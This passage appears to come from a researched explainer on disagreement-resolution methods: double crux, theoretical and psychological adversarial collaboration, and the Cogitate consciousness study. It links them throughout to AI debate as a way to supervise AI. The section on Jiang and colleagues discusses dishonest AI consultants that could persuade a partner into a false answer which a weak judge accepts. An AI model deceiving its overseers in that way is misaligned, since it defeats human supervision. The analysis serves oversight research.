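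The instructors also suspected that most people hold a belief for one main reason and add the others later. Lewis thinks this counts against the method. If careful thinkers rarely have cruxes, then finding one is a warning sign. Two people who agree that tax policy depends on the risk of a recession may both be giving that risk too much weight, and settling how large it is could lead them to agree on the wrong answer.

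Another reply is that cruxes come in degrees, so people can look for whichever claim would move them most. CFAR's original account already allowed for someone with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support the view. Lewis agrees that people should discuss the considerations that matter most to them, but thinks good philosophers already do this and that double crux adds only jargon. Each philosopher names the strongest considerations on their side, and they discuss these in order of how much each might change their views, moving on when another topic looks more promising. The considerations don't have to be decisive or shared.

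How often cruxes exist probably depends on the subject. One instructor thought the method best suited to people with similar goals who disagree about what to do, while Lewis's examples include the existence of God. Some newer rules for AI debate favor conclusions with many independent supports, and a judge can't settle such a conclusion by checking a single claim.

### Evidence on whether double crux works

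Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of double crux. The best figures come from a questionnaire that workshop staff gave to 124 participants after about 20 minutes of practice in pairs. Forty-nine percent reported finding a double crux. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 on average, only slightly above the 7.6 average among those who had not found one. The questionnaire did not test whether anyone's beliefs had become more accurate.

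At one workshop, staff taught double crux to half the participants, while the other half discussed what makes conversations go well or badly. The staff thought the double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. They also noticed that only this group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and that skill, rather than finding cruxes, might explain the difference.

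*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, an online proposal, describes a way to test double crux and similar methods. Its author planned to run the test, but no results seem to have appeared. Double crux has also been hard to pass on. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* reports that it had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, where people mostly learned it by word of mouth.

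A good trial would use questions with known answers and compare double crux with ordinary discussion between people who are just as cooperative. Without that comparison, the trial could not test Lewis's suspicion that the benefits come from the humility and good faith that the method requires from the start. Double crux is a plausible way to organize a conversation, but there is no good evidence yet that it leads people to the truth.

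### Disputes that no experiment can settle

Maya and Tom can survey the pupils, but many disputes in philosophy depend on claims that nobody knows how to test. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller propose a procedure for these disputes in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026). They found no philosophy journal article that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute.

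Their template has an advocate, who defends a theory, and a critic. It has five steps:

1. The two identify the theory's weak points and agree on what would answer the critic's concerns or show that the theory needs revision.
2. The critic writes the strongest possible version of the theory and practices defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they don't rest on a misunderstanding.
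4. The advocate answers the objections using only ideas already present in published versions of the theory. The two repeat this step and the previous one as often as they need to.
5. The collaboration ends when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument meets an objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas.

An objection counts only if the advocate cannot answer it easily, and without one the pair has nothing to publish. The advocate does not have to abandon the theory and the critic does not have to accept it, since McQueen and Müller consider either outcome unrealistic in most deep disputes. The pair can add a neutral mediator.

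McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, applied the template to Müller's theory of Algorithmic Idealism. McQueen, a realist, believes that reality fundamentally consists of a physical world. Müller's theory starts instead from abstract patterns, which can be written as strings of bits. At any moment, you are one such pattern, which includes all your experiences and memories. Another pattern follows by chance, most likely the one to which an ideal prediction method assigns the highest probability. Müller argues that your experiences would then probably unfold as if you lived in a world with simple laws.

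Müller uses his theory to solve a puzzle from cosmology. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations could assemble a brain complete with false memories. In some models, these "Boltzmann brains" vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so you are probably one of them. But then your memories of learning physics are probably false, and you have lost your reason for believing the model. In Müller's theory, the number of such brains does not matter. An ordinary next moment is far more predictable from your current pattern than suddenly falling apart in space, so you should expect the ordinary one.

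McQueen objected that it was unclear what the probabilities were probabilities of. If a self jumps from pattern to pattern, selves exist in addition to the patterns, and a friend's self could jump elsewhere and leave you talking to an empty shell. If a self is only a series of connected patterns, something has to connect them, and patterns outside space and time lack the usual continuity. Müller answered that his theory can make predictions without any concept of a self. Physicists also use the probabilities in quantum theory successfully, even though they disagree about what those probabilities mean. But he conceded that his own probabilities need more explanation, because researchers generally cannot check them by repeating an experiment that everyone can observe.

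McQueen also questioned the solution to the puzzle. Your pattern includes things you are not aware of, so a Boltzmann brain's pattern might contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable after all. Müller replied that a brain assembled by chance would almost always be unrelated to its surroundings. The exchange did not settle how people should predict their future when they have access to only part of their own pattern.

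McQueen and Müller consider their collaboration a success. They agreed that both objections call for further work, but not for changes to the theory's main postulates. They did not settle whether the external world is fundamental, and they leave readers to decide whether the theory meets the objections. They did find something like a crux, which is how far a theory has to explain its own concepts if it makes good predictions. Knowing this is useful, but the participants judged for themselves whether they had met their condition for success, and nobody can check who was right about the external world. In an AI debate on such a question, the judge would still have to pick a winner.

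### AI models that can concede

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with "disagreement resolution", their alternative that borrows from double crux. They used expert-level multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. Two models, called consultants, answered each question, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one was right. In the debates, each consultant defended its original answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, each consultant read the other's reasoning, listed every conflict between them, assessed who had the stronger argument on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They repeated this until they agreed or had used up five rounds. A weaker model, acting as judge, gave the final answer.

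One task was to find a step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o chose 6. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the debate, GPT-4o argued that 3 × 7 + 3 also makes 24, and Claude pointed out that this uses only three of the four numbers. The judge could check that by counting, and sided with Claude. Most of the questions were harder to judge.

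| Percentage correct | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after two independent advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The debates helped the judges no more than a list of the two answers would have. Judges scored much higher with debate than with no help, but one of the two consultants was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would score 50% on average. On the hardest set of questions, judges were right after only about 38% of debates, so the arguments seem to have misled them.

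Disagreement resolution did better than a coin toss, but on average slightly worse than always trusting the better consultant. With GPT-4o and Claude, it also did worse than two advisers who never read each other's arguments. Its advantage came from the other pair of models, where it beat every alternative.

To test whether the method simply led the weaker consultant to defer to the stronger one, Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time. Always trusting the same consultant would score about 50% on these questions. Across the twelve combinations of judge, consultants and question set, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. So discussion moved the consultants toward the truth more often than away from it. The exception was GPT-4o and Claude on the hardest questions, where accuracy after disagreement resolution was about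 35%.

Conceding helps only if consultants give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. When the two consultants disagreed, GPT-4o switched to the other answer about 87% of the time if its own was wrong and 86% of the time if its own was right. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rates were 48% and 27%, which helps explain why its pair did better. The models' stated confidence did little to identify errors, because they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

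The judges almost never rejected a wrong answer when the consultants agreed on it. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, including more than 200 in which that answer was wrong. Its accuracy in these cases therefore depended almost entirely on how often the consultants agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap" and acknowledge that it could lead people to rely too much on AI. In a debate, the judge at least hears someone argue for the right answer throughout.

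This is a serious weakness in a method for supervising AI systems that might be dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that dishonest models would threaten debate just as much. That seems too generous to disagreement resolution, because debate is supposed to give one model a reason to expose the other's lies. In disagreement resolution, if one model talks its partner into a false answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it. The researchers told consultants to seek agreement or to resist it, and had them choose the most persuasive of several drafts. Accuracy on one set of 126 questions stayed between 67% and 71%, but none of these consultants had a reason to defend an answer that it knew to be false.

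It is also unclear how much the cruxes contributed. Consultants were told to list all their conflicts, whereas Maya and Tom found one that would change both their answers. Since the debaters could not change their answers, permission to concede might explain the whole advantage. An experiment could test this by letting consultants concede without asking them to analyze their conflicts.

The advantage also depended on having a weak judge. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges of GPT-4o and Claude by how well they did alone, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest group, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. A capable judge can apparently learn something from an argument that the consultants would otherwise settle between themselves. All the judges were AI models, so it is unclear whether people would benefit similarly, or whether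 they would question a consensus more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

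## Adversarial collaboration in psychology

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers look for the claim on which they differ, as people do in double crux, and then run a study of it together. Scientists more often publish critical articles about each other, which Kahneman calls "angry science". In his experience, critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side's position, and hardly anyone concedes a point in reply. Each camp also keeps choosing its own experiments. Kahneman thinks this choice introduces bias, because intuition leads researchers to experiments that are likely to support their theory. An adversary pushes for experiments that might count against their theory. An AI debater can attack the evidence its opponent presents, but it usually can't insist on a fairer experiment.

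### The procedure

After their own project, Mellers and colleagues drew up rules for future collaborators. Later projects have added to these rules, and a full collaboration now has about eight steps.

1. The researchers choose their opponents. Participants in past projects told Isch, Tetlock and Clark, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), that this choice matters a great deal, because some people lack the temperament for such work and a project with the wrong partner may never finish. An opponent should also have defended the rival view in print. Otherwise the collaboration may test a version of it that its real supporters would disown.
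2. They state exactly what they disagree about. Rival groups often use the same word for different things, and no experiment can settle a difference in vocabulary.
3. They agree on an operationalization, a way of measuring or observing what the claim is about. This stops either side from picking a measure that flatters its theory, and leaves the loser less room to complain that the experiment measured the wrong thing.
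4. Each side records its predictions, which results would change its mind, and how it would explain an unwelcome one. This makes it harder to reinterpret the results later. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, for example, researchers who expected to find a problem on campus said in advance that they would count 20% support for restrictions as problematic.
5. They appoint an arbiter, often earlier than this, to keep the records, settle disputes and control the data. If one side withdraws after seeing the results, the arbiter can publish with the other, so a loser cannot bury the study.
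6. They preregister the predictions and the planned analysis. Nobody can then try several analyses and report only the most favorable, or present an idea that came from the data as a prediction. They can still add other analyses if they label them as afterthoughts.
7. They run the study, leaving data collection to the arbiter or a neutral laboratory, or repeating it in rival laboratories, so that neither side suspects the other of mishandling it. The 2001 rules tell everyone to expect the first study to be inconclusive and let each side propose one more. A researcher who dislikes the first result then has to test an explanation for it instead of merely asserting one.
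8. They publish one article together, as they promised to do whatever the outcome. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion of a fixed length. This keeps two conflicting accounts of the data out of the journals, and it also keeps the joint text from hiding the disagreement.

Few projects have followed every step, and some of the outcomes below depend on which ones the researchers left out.

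### Goal setting

In a 1988 collaboration, Latham, Erez and Locke tested whether people work harder toward a goal they helped set. Latham believed that participation made little difference to people's commitment or performance, while Erez believed it made a good deal of difference, and both had experiments to support them. Each began by systematically reviewing the other's studies, according to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists. With Locke as mediator, they then designed four experiments around the differences in their methods.

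The main cause was the difference in instructions. When Erez assigned people a goal, she told them what it was in a few words. Latham also gave them a reason for it, an approach the three called "tell and sell". People accepted a goal with a reason about as readily as one they had helped to choose, but they responded less well to a curt order. Participation looked valuable in Erez's experiments and unimportant in Latham's because the two had compared it with different ways of assigning goals. Other details contributed, including how hard the goals were and whether people had already set goals of their own.

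This is probably the method's clearest success. The researchers found that changing one condition accounted for most of the conflict. Comparisons between AI debate and consultancy can have the same problem, because how well debate compares depends on how good the single adviser is.

### The conjunction fallacy

The dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman was partly about the word "and". Participants read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. One group estimated how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers, and another estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group tended to give a higher number, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled their picture of a feminist bank teller. Hertwig suspected that some of them read "and" as in "we invited friends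 and colleagues", which includes people who are only friends or only colleagues.

Hertwig had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment in Munich, with 30 students in each group. The students estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the second estimate fell to 125.

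Kahneman thought "who are" revealed the answer by drawing attention to the logic. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" instead. Kahneman accepted this wording but predicted that people would still make the error, while Hertwig predicted they would not. Their three experiments differed mainly in the number of filler items, such as "high school teachers", that each participant also had to estimate.

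| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one filler item | Experiment 2: no filler items | Experiment 3: five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction for "and are" held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. None of the three researchers expected the filler items to matter. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed afterwards that these items lead people to make comparisons, but disagreed about the effect of comparing. Kahneman argued that comparing groups makes people think in terms of typical members, whereas a single question lets them notice what the words mean. Hertwig pointed out that the five filler items lowered the estimate for bank tellers by a third but barely changed the "and are" estimate. A researcher could therefore make the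 error appear or disappear by choosing different items.

Both explanations fit the results in the table, and the rules did not allow a fourth experiment. Kahneman listed several experiments that could have distinguished between the two explanations, such as asking participants to mark on a diagram what they took "and" to mean. Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020), in *How do scientific views change?*, regret that rules that made the project fair also ended it.

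Later evidence favors Kahneman on the original question. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues reported a preregistered replication of the study with 1,032 participants. The error appeared again in the Linda story, and they found no support for an ambiguous "and" as its cause. They found no error in a second story, about a man called James, which had also failed to produce one in the first experiment of 2001. The error is therefore real but depends on the material, as the later evidence showed even though neither Hertwig nor Kahneman conceded at the time.

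### Income and happiness

Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. They used a large Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that point. He prompted 33,391 employed adults through their phones at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale, and collected about 1.7 million ratings.

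Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalyzed the phone data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with Mellers as the neutral party. They suspected that the Gallup questions could detect misery but not separate the fairly happy from the very happy, because most people said yes to the questions about feeling good. If so, Kahneman and Deaton had really found that unhappiness stops falling at a certain income. So they looked separately at the less happy and the happier people at each income level.

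Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped. Among everyone else it kept rising, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked at averages, and Kahneman had wrongly extended it to the whole population. The effect of income was small, with median happiness differing by about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

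The explanation accounts for both earlier results and gives a reason for each mistake. But the three collaborators knew both results when they devised it, and they tested it on data that one of them had already analyzed. The explanation would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared in a new sample.

### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some think they do, others think both sides are equally rigid, and a third group thinks people at the two extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of all three views.

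The adversaries started with 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research. Each adversary rated every measure on its merits and for hidden political bias, and the group dropped any that even one adversary considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. The team then tested 26 pairs of political statements and 46 sources of information on about 2,000 people to find statements that favored the left and the right equally and sources that both sides trusted. One pair stated that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

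In the two main studies, 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of several statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. A moderator who had not helped to design the studies analyzed the results. In the first study, conservatives moved toward the evidence by an average of 17.7 points and liberals by 20.4. In the second, conservatives moved by 12.8 points and liberals by 14.7. Across both studies, people who placed themselves one standard deviation further to the right moved about one point less. Those who were one standard deviation more extreme moved between 1.0 and 1.5 points less. When Bowes and colleagues measured conservatism by people's feelings about issues such as abortion, they found no reliable link between conservatism and how far people moved.

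The adversaries agreed on these numbers and on a joint conclusion. If any group stood out, moderates were the least rigid and people on the far right the most, but the differences were probably too small to be of much practical use. The team expected some researchers to take a small difference in the predicted direction as support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, and others to take a difference close to zero as support for equality. The team had decided not to fix in advance how large a difference would matter, because any threshold seemed arbitrary and they wanted to interpret the results together. That is understandable, but a threshold could have decided between the two readings. The project did weaken the claim, made by many psychologists, that ideology and rigidity are strongly related in general.

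Giving every adversary a veto also has a drawback. A researcher can veto a measure because it is biased or because it would show that they are wrong, and the others may be unable to tell which. The surviving measure may therefore show an unusually small difference between the groups. Bowes and colleagues say that other measures would almost certainly have given different results.

### Why participants seldom concede

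Kahneman expected most collaborations to end without either side changing its mind. He explained this with experiments that he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, ran about 40 years before his lecture. They had different theories about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design a study, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then get that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a researcher's IQ. When she finally designed a test of his theory and the result went her way, he also found a way to reconcile it with his own view.

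Kahneman did not think people do this dishonestly. Before an experiment, it is hard to reason from a theory to a result that the theory does not seem to allow. A small change to the theory might produce the result, but the researcher has no reason to look for it and sincerely agrees that the test is fair. Once the result is in, the researcher can work backward from it and soon finds the change. Written predictions expose this retreat but do not prevent it. Kahneman even predicted that theorists in a set of large projects on consciousness would break a signed commitment to take unwelcome results seriously.

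Kahneman gave himself as another example. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioral priming, such as one in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. When other researchers discredited much of this work, he publicly retracted the chapter about it, but he could not name any important opinion of his that had changed. He concluded that people usually believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion.

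A capable AI debater would presumably be at least as quick as Treisman to explain away an awkward fact, and the judge would have to decide whether the explanation was sound or just convenient. Asking both debaters to state in advance which facts would count against them might help, as it does in adversarial collaboration, because the judge could at least see who had changed position.

### What participants report

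Isch and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the method. They contacted all 87 researchers from 18 projects, and 29 researchers from 13 of those projects responded. Twenty-four completed a questionnaire and the rest gave interviews. Three of the 29 had been arbiters.

When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave an answer that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Some in this last group said they had learned when each theory holds. One objected to the question, saying that scientists' beliefs have no place in science. Because the question covered both sides, the 34% is not the share of people who changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that everyone had moved by about the same amount or that the opponent had moved toward them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough.

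No respondent said that the results favored their opponent. Some should have if the projects had produced winners and losers and both had answered frankly. The results may have been mixed, or the losers may not have replied, or they may have replied but not thought that they had lost. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, although Kahneman's account makes the last one easy to believe.

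Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because they had to negotiate every choice of method. But most also thought the result was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. When asked about personal conflict, participants most often said there had been none. The arbiters' accounts suggest that avoiding it took some effort. They paused heated meetings and moved the two sides into separate email threads, and one analyzed the data without knowing which condition was which, to avoid favoring either side.

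Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would take part in another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only under particular circumstances. One would not, and one had retired and did not answer. These figures probably overstate support among participants in general, because everyone who replied came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it. Isch and colleagues knew of one collaboration that had broken down, after which the authors published separately, but nobody from an unfinished collaboration replied. The 27 make up only 31% of the 87 people contacted.

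The same selection probably affects the scientific results. A researcher who suspects that a theory is weak has good reason to decline an invitation to test it. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people on the edges of a camp when its leaders refuse. AI developers have an advantage because they can assign a model to defend any position, but an assigned advocate may not know the theory as well as its supporters do, or care about it as much.

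### Three theories of memory

Most adversarial collaborations end with one article, which gives a theory little time to change. The project that Cowan and colleagues describe ran for several years in three laboratories, each with its own theory of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. Robert Logie, who led the project, writes in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* that it grew out of a conversation about a conference poster, which showed that people could do a spatial task without getting worse at remembering digits.

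The theories disagreed about why this might happen. In Logie's theory, storage and processing use separate brain systems, so people should be able to do both at once as long as neither task exceeds their ability. In the other two theories, both tasks draw on the same limited attention, so each should suffer when done together.

*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this. In one of them, participants saw a series of letters, checked simple sums for ten seconds, and then recalled the letters. The researchers first adjusted each task until the participant got about 80% right when doing it alone. Doing both tasks together made people worse at remembering the letters, as only the two attention theories predicted. It had little or no effect on their arithmetic, as only Logie's theory predicted.

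A second study compared people aged from 18 to 81 and asked them to give one task priority over the other. Logie's theory and one of the attention theories both predicted that age would make no difference, while the third theory predicted that younger people would be better at shifting their priorities. Older people were just as good at shifting priorities, but doing two tasks at once harmed their performance more. Only the third theory could explain this larger effect, so again no theory predicted everything.

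The senior researchers kept their theories but, according to Cowan and colleagues, revised them to account for data that supporters might have preferred to ignore. As the theories were revised to fit the same results, their predictions became more similar. The later paper *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?* lists the changes each theory would need to fit an experiment on aging. For one result, two theories needed no change, while the third needed the extra assumption that older people make up for weaker non-verbal abilities by putting the material into words.

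Cowan and colleagues apply a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to adjustments like this. He called a theory progressive if its revisions keep it useful for explaining old and new evidence, and degenerating if they only protect it. The assumption about older people would be progressive if it led to a successful new prediction, for instance that stopping them from using words would remove the effect. Supporters of a theory nearly always think their own is progressive.

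Each group in the project also had to predict every result, often in a hurry, and the groups did not always record which predictions followed from the core of a theory and which were guesses. A failed guess was only weak evidence against a theory. Cowan and colleagues wish they had discussed this beforehand. Collaborators, or debaters before a judge, could avoid the problem by recording with each prediction how much it matters to their case.

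### When both sides are partly right

Adversarial collaborations often produce mixed results. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that the results tended to show both sides had been exaggerating. Kahneman reports that all three of his experimental collaborations before his lecture produced messy results, with failed predictions on each side. In one, he disagreed with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec about regret. They had found that older people dwell more on what they did not do than on what they did. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret is wistful rather than painful. The joint study found that it was mostly wistful but could also be intense.

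Adversarial collaboration is to some extent likely to find each side right under its own conditions, because opponents usually start with real results that conflict and the joint study may reproduce both. Because they have to sign the same article, they may also settle on wording that everyone can accept. Cowan and colleagues report such a case from the 1990s, when a journal editor invited Cowan and a critic, Michel Treisman, to resolve a dispute about short-term memory through joint experiments. The two still disagreed about the results after running the experiments. There was too little space for two discussions, so they compromised on the text, and Cowan and colleagues say the prospect of a prestigious publication made this easier.

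A finding that both sides are partly right is a discovery if it identifies a condition that other people can check, and changing that condition changes the result. The goal-setting project meets this standard because an experimenter can add or remove the reason for a goal. The Linda experiments meet it for the filler items, but not for either explanation of why those items matter. The division between happier and less happy people also identifies a condition, but it needs a new test. The rigidity project did not discover when each view holds. Supporters of either view can cite the same small difference as support only because nobody fixed beforehand how large it had to be.

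Readers can often learn more from these projects than the participants do. Readers have no theory to protect, and they get data that both sides accept, predictions made before the study, and each side's explanation afterwards. Kahneman thought the method advances science in this way, since everyone except the theorist can eventually see that a theory is degenerating. He pointed out that the researchers behind behavioral priming never conceded, but graduate students now know not to build a career on it.

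This is encouraging for AI debate, which also depends on an outsider and does not require either debater to concede. But the outsiders in Kahneman's example are mostly other psychologists, who have the expertise and the years needed to tell a reasonable revision from a desperate one. A judge in an AI debate would have neither. The judge may also have to choose between two answers when each is true under certain conditions. Debate designers could avoid this by letting a debater defend the conditional answer, but somebody would first have to think of it, and the researchers in these projects mostly found it in the data.

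### Collaborations that use AI

AI systems have begun to take over some of this work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help settle a dispute between two camps. People who look at a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when that group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

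The models extracted the competing claims from the two sides' work, organized them, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority in general, and did so more when it was also a minority where they lived. After seeing these results, the two sides moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

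That is a better outcome than Kahneman would have led us to expect, but it is unclear whether the models produced it. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group in which similar opponents worked without AI. The question was also narrow, and researchers may find it easier to give way on the size of one effect than on a theory they have defended for decades. However, neither camp had much reason to think the models favored the other side, as it might with a human arbiter. Mellers and colleagues think this can make the process seem fairer.

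In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) automated the whole process of adversarial collaboration in a simulation. Language models represented three theories of how people sort things into categories. In the first, people compare a new item with remembered examples. In the second, they use a simple rule and memorize the exceptions. In the third, they group similar items into clusters and form new clusters when needed.

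A program turned each theory into working computer models. The agents proposed experiments for which the theories predicted different results, and the system chose the one it estimated would be most informative. A simulated participant then supplied the results. It behaved according to one of the three theories, so the researchers knew which theory the system should favor. The system updated its confidence in each theory, the agents criticized one another and revised their models, and the cycle repeated.

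The right theory always won when the participant followed it without error. The researchers then randomized up to 40% of the responses. The theory about remembered examples still won every time, and the one about clusters did well except at the highest level of noise. The theory about rules and exceptions could no longer be recovered once more than 10% of the responses were random, and false rival theories began to fit the data better. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the program was better at writing models for the other two theories. If so, the true theory lost because its model was poorly written, just as the honest side in a debate can lose by arguing badly.

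The simulation was also easier than real science because one of the three theories was always true. In the working-memory project, none of the three theories predicted all the results. An automated system that only ranks the theories it receives would still have put one of them first.

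## Testing rival theories of consciousness

Adversarial collaborators agree on predictions in advance so that a failed prediction will count against a theory. In the Cogitate project, two theories of consciousness each failed a prediction that their supporters had agreed to. The Templeton World Charity Foundation had set up five adversarial collaborations on consciousness, and Cogitate was the first to report results.

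Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it widely, so that many separate processes can use it. Its supporters expect a sudden burst of activity, called "ignition", when this happens, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

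Integrated information theory, from Giulio Tononi and colleagues, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence its own state, and measures the amount of consciousness with a mathematical quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the network responsible for consciousness to lie mainly in the posterior cortex, toward the back of the brain.

Each camp had mostly run its own kind of experiment. Mudrik (2025) cites an analysis in which a study's methods alone were enough to predict which theory it would support. A test that both camps had approved might avoid this.

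### The design

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. Participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when particular ones appeared. All the pictures were easy to see, so faint images could not explain a failed prediction. The team scanned 120 participants with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains.

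Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and the conditions for passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analyzed the data. They used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their methods and kept the rest for the test.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person is conscious of? | The prefrontal cortex has to carry it | The posterior cortex carries it, and prefrontal activity adds nothing |
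| When is the activity present? | In brief prefrontal bursts, when a picture appears and when it disappears | In the posterior cortex for as long as the picture lasts |
| Which areas synchronize? | The prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the posterior cortex, throughout the experience |

### The results

To test the predictions about location, the team trained a computer program to tell from brain activity what a participant was looking at. With the electrode data, the program could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using posterior activity and about 70% using prefrontal activity, compared with 50% for guessing. The workspace theory's prediction would pass only if the program could also tell from prefrontal activity which way a picture was turned. The team found no evidence of this in the electrode or fMRI data. With the MEG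 data, the program was right about 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from other areas. Using posterior activity in the electrode data, the program identified the direction of a face about 95% of the time.

Integrated information theory predicted that adding prefrontal activity to posterior activity would not make the program more accurate, and it did not. But this result also fits the workspace theory, whose supporters think the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it. The team had also classed the location prediction as non-critical for integrated information theory, so a failure would have counted little against that theory.

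The timing results favored integrated information theory. Activity at 25 of 657 posterior electrodes lasted as long as the picture, which was enough to pass the test. However, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen. The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared. There, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The method could detect this pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of a response when the picture disappeared the most serious problem for the workspace theory, because what the participants saw had clearly changed.

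Both theories failed the main test of synchronization. Visual areas synchronized with areas that respond to faces or objects, but only at low frequencies and for less than 0.75 seconds, although the pictures in this test lasted at least a second. The lack of sustained synchronization was the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. The team also found no synchronization with the prefrontal cortex at the time the workspace theory required. It then tried another measure, based on signal strength, and found a brief connection that fitted the workspace theory. The researchers added this analysis after the planned one had failed, so it is a reason for a new test but does not reverse the failure.

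### How each camp explained its failure

Each camp could respond in the published article. Dehaene suggested that participants became aware of each picture and then thought about something else before it vanished, so they never consciously registered its disappearance and the workspace had nothing to broadcast. He proposed making the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having an object pass behind a screen. He also argued that neurons that represent different things are so intermixed in the prefrontal cortex that these recording methods could easily miss information there.

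Dehaene's first explanation is plausible, but both camps had agreed beforehand that participants would be conscious of each picture for its full duration. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people saw the pictures, but not how long they saw them. If Dehaene is right, the other theory's success on timing is also in doubt, because posterior activity would have continued after people stopped being aware of the picture.

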